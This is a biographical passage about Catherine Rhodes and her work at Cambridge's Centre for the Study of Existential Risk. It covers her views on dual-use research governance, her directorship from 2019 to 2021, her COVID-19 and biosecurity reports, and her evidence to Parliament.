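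In her chapter, Rhodes argues that science and society have obligations to each other. Society pays for research and lives with its consequences, so scientists should take account of public concerns, advise policymakers and accept some limits. In return, society should fund science, educate people well enough to discuss it, and protect scientific freedom where this does not seriously conflict with other values. Policymakers have to balance the two sides, and Rhodes thinks they should find out how a proposed rule would affect laboratories before adopting it.

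International bodies had been placing more responsibility on scientists. The World Health Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health and members of the Biological Weapons Convention all encouraged codes of conduct and training. Rhodes welcomed these efforts but thought them insufficient on their own. She said in the interview that such problems are "never going to be just the responsibility of one group". She saw little reason to expect scientists to notice the danger in a line of research if policymakers gave no sign that it worried them.

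She included the public because research such as the H5N1 work can bring both large benefits and serious risks. In her view, society should help decide how to balance them and should not single out scientists for blame when something goes wrong.

But even when responsibility is shared, someone has to make the final decision. In 2012 that decision was whether to publish two papers, and the groups Rhodes lists could reasonably have disagreed about it. In her chapter, she quotes the World Health Organization's view that scientific freedom, public health and security all matter and that none should have absolute priority. She does not say when security should prevail or whether the board was right to change its mind. She concludes, more practically, that countries still lacked a coordinated approach to funding, overseeing and publishing such experiments, even though a pathogen from one country's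 laboratory could threaten all of them.

### Governance as a source of risk

That gap is part of a broader subject that Rhodes addressed in Los Angeles in March 2017, at a colloquium on catastrophic and existential risk. According to CSER, she spoke about managing risk through international governance and about the particular challenges of governing biological weapons. In the resulting paper, *Risks and risk management in systems of international governance* (Rhodes, 2018), she argues that such systems are essential for dealing with climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, but can also create risks because of geopolitical tension, uncoordinated action and inadequate funding, among other causes. She wanted existential risk researchers to study governance systems as well as the hazards those systems are supposed to control.

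This covers two claims. Weak governance may fail to reduce an existing danger, which was her concern in 2010 about the fragmented rules on biotechnology. It may also add a danger, as in the dispute over influenza samples, where a treaty gave Indonesia an argument for withholding them. The second claim is more distinctive, but it is harder to prove because it requires some idea of how states would have behaved without the treaty. In the interview, Rhodes spoke mostly about the first, in which governance lags behind technology, and said she had no answer yet on where the risk comes from. She was surer that technology is never the sole cause, since people decide how to develop and use it.

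Economic competition helps to explain why governance lags. Governments expect new technologies to bring growth, so a country that sees an advantage in having looser rules than others has a strong incentive to adopt them. This makes it hard for countries to act together, even when common rules would make them all safer. Rhodes described the same problem in 2007, when she warned that strictly controlled work could move abroad, but here governments have a motive to attract it.

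In response, she suggested slowing the development or application of some technologies until people could work out the risks and how to manage them. She called this "a hugely controversial kind of thing to put forward" and "a difficult sell to many states", because the same technologies promise large benefits. She did not say which technologies to slow, for how long or by what means. A country that slowed down alone would face the competitive pressure she had just described, so the proposal depends on international cooperation, which is already hard to obtain.

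Artificial intelligence appears only in passing in the interview. The host mentioned it when asking about technological races, and Rhodes answered by discussing economic competition in general. She referred to AI only once, naming it and the life sciences among the technologies that governments expect to be important for growth. She offered no view on its risks or on how to regulate it.

The host also asked whether scientists were right to fear that regulation would hamper their research. Rhodes answered that policy can both help and hinder research. Governments fund and promote science, but researchers tend to experience regulation as restrictions and forms. She added that some scientists ask for rules. Researchers working on gene drives, which spread a chosen genetic trait through a wild population, had sought guidance on assessing the risks because existing regulations did not quite fit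 their work.

She thought that scientists who avoid policymaking are more likely to face rules that obstruct their work, since even well-meaning officials may misunderstand how research is done. Individual scientists have little time for policymaking, so she suggested working through academies and professional associations, which can answer government consultations on behalf of many people. But an academy has its members' interests to protect, and its advice cannot replace the public's part in the decision.

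She cited controls on gene sequence data, which the horizon scan had also covered, as an example of a rule that could go wrong. Most existing regulation concerns physical material. She said that before extending it to digital information, policymakers need to understand how scientists exchange sequences and whether research depends on keeping some of them open.

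## Executive director of the Centre from 2019 to 2021, and afterwards

According to CSER, Rhodes became executive director in April 2019, with primary responsibility for leading and managing the Centre's research and operations. She succeeded Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding executive director, who became co-director. CRASSH credits him with turning the Centre from a concept into a working institution, including by securing its funding and recruiting its researchers. Simon Beard became academic programme manager under Rhodes, and Haydn Belfield remained academic project manager.

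By then the Centre had secured funding beyond its 2018 deadline. In CSER's *Fundraising Success*, Rhodes and Ó hÉigeartaigh announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching money from foundations and individual donors, to support research from 2019 to 2024. Each would also lead one of the Centre's two main partnerships. Rhodes would lead the work with BioRISC, the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, where she was a senior research associate. Ó hÉigeartaigh would lead AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme with another Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

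Donors often funded work on particular subjects, and their interests shaped the Centre's hiring. In Rhodes's first six months the Centre hired three research associates and two part-time assistants. The Isaac Newton Trust paid for a post on global justice, the Grantham Foundation for one on population and the environment, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation for most of a one-year post on responsible innovation. The assistants joined Ellen Quigley, who was advising the university on responsible investment. The Centre hired three more people in early 2020 with another Templeton grant.

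When the pandemic closed the office, staff worked from home and the Centre postponed its April 2020 conference and several public lectures. It still took on six researchers between May and September, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020). They included Freya Jephcott, who studied epidemics that health systems fail to notice, and Tom Hobson, who studied the military use of new technologies, particularly biological ones.

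Rhodes co-authored two "solution scans" on COVID-19, which listed possible measures against the disease other than drugs and vaccines. William Sutherland, who had also worked on the 2017 horizon scan, was first author of both. The first was a report for people managing lockdowns and the return to normal life, and the second was a peer-reviewed paper that used the virus as a case study for respiratory viruses in general. Officials can use such lists to find measures they have overlooked, but they still need evidence of how well each measure works to choose between them.

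### The research areas and the AI work

CSER divided its research into global biological threats, environmental dangers, AI, and ways of managing extreme risks from technology in general. Rhodes worked mainly on the biological threats. She was responsible for the whole Centre, but other people did its AI research.

Ó hÉigeartaigh led that work. Shahar Avin ran role-playing exercises about possible futures for AI, more than thirty of them by September 2019, and some of the players came from leading AI laboratories. He and Belfield advised the European Union's expert group on its AI ethics guidelines, and Belfield spent a month that summer at an AI company in San Francisco. Jess Whittlestone, who studied AI ethics and policy at the Leverhulme Centre, moved to the Centre as a senior research associate in 2020. *Toward Trustworthy AI*, a report on how AI developers can make claims that others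 can check, had many authors, including Avin, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh but not Rhodes. CSER's *Report Jan June 2020* (2020) lists it among the Centre's publications.

She did co-write one substantial discussion of AI, in a 2019 report with her colleague Luke Kemp for the Global Challenges Foundation. Because they share credit for the whole text, it cannot establish her individual opinion. In the reprinted version, *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) note a debate over whether anyone can regulate AI as a class, because it is a set of techniques rather than a single technology. They think some uses are specific enough to govern, including cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work).

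In 2019 no international law dealt directly with the development of such intelligence. Companies regulated themselves with help from outside experts, and the Centre was one of the expert groups in contact with them. Rhodes and Kemp cite a 2017 survey that found only 15 of 45 development projects were directly involved in safety research. They say the legitimacy and possible dangers of self-regulation need attention, but do not propose a treaty.

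AI is one of eight hazards in the report, which also covers inequality and ecological collapse as underlying causes of catastrophe. For each, Rhodes and Kemp describe the existing rules and organisations and identify the gaps. They define a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population.

By Rhodes and Kemp's figures, a super-volcanic eruption happens about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact about once in several hundred thousand. Yet a United Nations committee and an international warning network deal with asteroids, while no global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk. This may be partly because people can hope to deflect an asteroid but cannot stop an eruption. That makes it more important to prepare for eruptions, however, and Rhodes and Kemp found little preparation.

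This test is more useful than the one in Rhodes's 2010 book because it measures what protection exists against a given danger, rather than whether assorted rules form a related group. Coverage is still a poor guide to results. Climate change has one of the fullest sets of institutions in the report, yet Rhodes and Kemp judge that these have failed to steer the world away from dangerous warming.

The report quantifies a long-standing complaint of Rhodes's about biological weapons control. The body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention had around 500 staff and a yearly budget of about €70 million, while the Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people. The report came out in the last months before COVID-19 spread around the world. It repeats the finding of the Global Health Security Index, an international assessment, that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic.

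### Building a field of research

Early in 2019 Rhodes and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström edited a special issue of the journal *Foresight* on existential risk. Its ten peer-reviewed papers came out of a two-month programme in Gothenburg in autumn 2017, with daily seminars and guests from many disciplines. In their editorial, which CSER excerpts, they accept that the study of existential risk was not yet an academic discipline and present the programme as one attempt to move it in that direction. Because the papers all came from one programme, the issue was not a survey of the field.

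Another project, the Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), tried to gather all relevant publications in a bibliography designed to update itself every month. Gorm Shackelford was first author of the 2019 paper describing it, and Rhodes was third of nineteen.

In a systematic review, researchers try to find and assess all the published evidence on a question. Someone first has to read thousands of titles and abstracts and decide which publications meet the criteria for inclusion. TERRA shares this reading among volunteers and uses machine learning to automate part of it. CSER reports that 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts in the first ten months, which is an average of at least 196 each.

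Shackelford and his co-authors say that several challenges remain before systematic reviews can rely on these methods. One obvious danger is that the software could misjudge a paper's relevance and leave it out, and nobody would then look for it. Screening also only shows whether a publication is on the subject. Somebody still has to read it and judge its argument, which matters a great deal in a field with so little direct evidence.

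Rhodes also co-authored the second bioengineering horizon scan, published in 2020. Kemp led the scan, and its 38 participants were a larger and more international group than those of 2017. Their twenty issues included the regulation of genomic data, malicious uses of chemicals that act on the nervous system, and gene drives in agriculture.

The Centre wanted governments to do more of this kind of work themselves. In August 2019 it published *Managing global catastrophic risks*, which argues that political leaders have too little incentive to think beyond the short term and that their officials often lack technical expertise or imagination. It recommends that governments improve their risk management, decision-making and study of possible futures, take a more complete view of extreme risks, and build more scientific capacity. The full report divides these recommendations into 59 options.

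Rhodes's recorded role was to present the report as executive director. In the University of Cambridge's *Governments are failing to understand global catastrophic risks*, she calls the options clear and achievable, and says that Britain was ahead of its peers in national risk assessment and horizon scanning but also needed new approaches. Within eighteen months, she told a parliamentary committee that Britain's understanding of risk had served it badly.

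### Advice to Parliament and the work at BioRISC

Rhodes began advising Parliament before she was director. On 27 November 2018 she spoke in the House of Commons on whether Britain was ready for a pandemic, alongside Piers Millett and David Heymann, an epidemiologist who had led the World Health Organization's response to SARS in 2003. The APPG for Future Generations, a parliamentary group, held the event. Its page, *Bio-Technologies and Pandemics*, confirms the year, which a later Centre report misprints as 2019. It also calls Rhodes executive director, a post she did not yet hold.

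While Millett talked about technology, including a vaccine that researchers had designed in a week, Rhodes talked about trust. According to CSER's *APPG Future Generations* (2019), she argued that a disease would sooner or later get past any defences, so society also had to be able to cope and recover. This depended on fair treatment between countries. In the 2009 swine flu outbreak, seven industrialised states had advance contracts with vaccine makers and dominated the supply, although they were not the countries likely to suffer most. She suggested that governments could at least promise not to repeat this.

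Rhodes thought most people in Britain did not know the country had a pandemic strategy. They would not expect hospitals to turn away the mildly ill or councils to use community buildings as mortuaries, she thought, so they might mistake these planned measures for signs of failure. She wanted people to know in advance where to get advice, which neighbours would need help and what they themselves could contribute.

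BioRISC gave Rhodes another route to policymakers. Its launch, in the House of Lords in July 2019, marked a year since the government published its Biological Security Strategy. BioRISC then held a workshop in Cambridge to choose the most important research questions for British biosecurity. The organisers had planned to choose a hundred, but the resulting paper was called *80 Questions for UK Biological Security*. Kemp was its first author, and Rhodes and Malcolm Dando were among the co-authors.

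That year Rhodes also contributed to three submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into biosecurity and human health. She led the drafting of BioRISC's submission, co-wrote one that grew out of a discussion at Oxford, and submitted her own on international coordination and coherence, the subject of her 2010 book. The general election then delayed the inquiry's hearings.

On 21 January 2020, she and Des Browne, a former defence secretary who worked with BioRISC, were invited speakers at a closed briefing for members of Parliament on the difficulty of coordinating government departments against biological threats. Britain confirmed its first COVID-19 cases ten days later.

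### Evidence after a year of COVID-19

Rhodes gave her fullest public assessment of British policy on 3 February 2021, when she appeared on behalf of BioRISC before the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. She already knew two of its members, Browne and Martin Rees, a founder of the Centre. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) records her answers.

Rhodes said the 2018 British strategy needed updating, and her main criticism was that it had no plan for carrying it out. The American biodefence strategy from about the same time gave roughly a third of its length to implementation. The British strategy gave it one page, which described who would oversee the work. Even that oversight had apparently lapsed, as Browne said that the governing board had met twice in two years and that the cabinet-level committee above it had disappeared in July 2019. Rhodes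 wanted a central unit that outsiders could see and deal with.

She thought the government had acted late because it had treated the disease as something distant. It had not fixed known shortages of protective equipment, and hospitals that ran at 95 to 98 per cent of capacity every winter had no room for a surge. "I did not expect the public to respond so co-operatively, for so long," she told the committee. This co-operation seems to conflict with her 2018 warning, since most people complied even though the restrictions came as a shock to nearly everyone. But compliance alone does not refute the warning, because people may follow rules out of fear or solidarity while trusting the government very little.

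On dual-use research, she again pointed to the gap between rules made for physical materials and a science that now relies on data, this time in export controls. Rees asked whether anyone could enforce rules against one or two determined people in a private laboratory. Rhodes agreed that it would be difficult and turned to educating scientists, but warned that a course that explains the dangers in detail may also instruct someone who wants to cause harm. Open publication of pathogen sequences raised a similar dilemma, because health agencies need the data too. She hoped that scientists and security officials could work out a compromise, but did not describe one.

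When asked whether the Synthetic Biology Leadership Council could take on biosecurity, Rhodes said she preferred a body with a wider remit, because advances in other fields, such as nanotechnology for delivering drugs, might also help to deliver a weapon. But she thought it was an odd time to create institutions, before anyone had learned the lessons of the pandemic, and feared that new ones would focus too much on COVID-19. The two positions are compatible if the wider body comes later. Waiting is risky, though, because, as she had said herself, governments panic during an outbreak and neglect the subject afterwards.

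Her single recommendation was to build general resilience, particularly at local level, with health workers who can investigate outbreaks and already have their communities' trust. Spending on resilience helps against several threats at once, including ones nobody has foreseen. Cassidy Nelson of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another witness, instead asked for a body responsible for preparing against the whole range of biological threats. Resilience alone would not meet Nelson's concern, because local preparedness does not provide oversight of laboratory experiments.

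### After 2021

Rhodes stepped down as executive director in 2021, though public accounts don't give the month. She remained an affiliate of both the Centre and BioRISC, and her profile on the website of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), *Dr Catherine Rhodes*, still listed her as a research affiliate in June 2026. Public sources show no new post, new research or statement on AI from her between 2022 and 2026. In 2024, *An Anthology of Global Risk* reprinted two works she co-wrote, the TERRA paper and the report with Kemp.

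Ó hÉigeartaigh served as interim director until Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over in July 2023, according to CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed at the Centre to focus on AI governance and safety.
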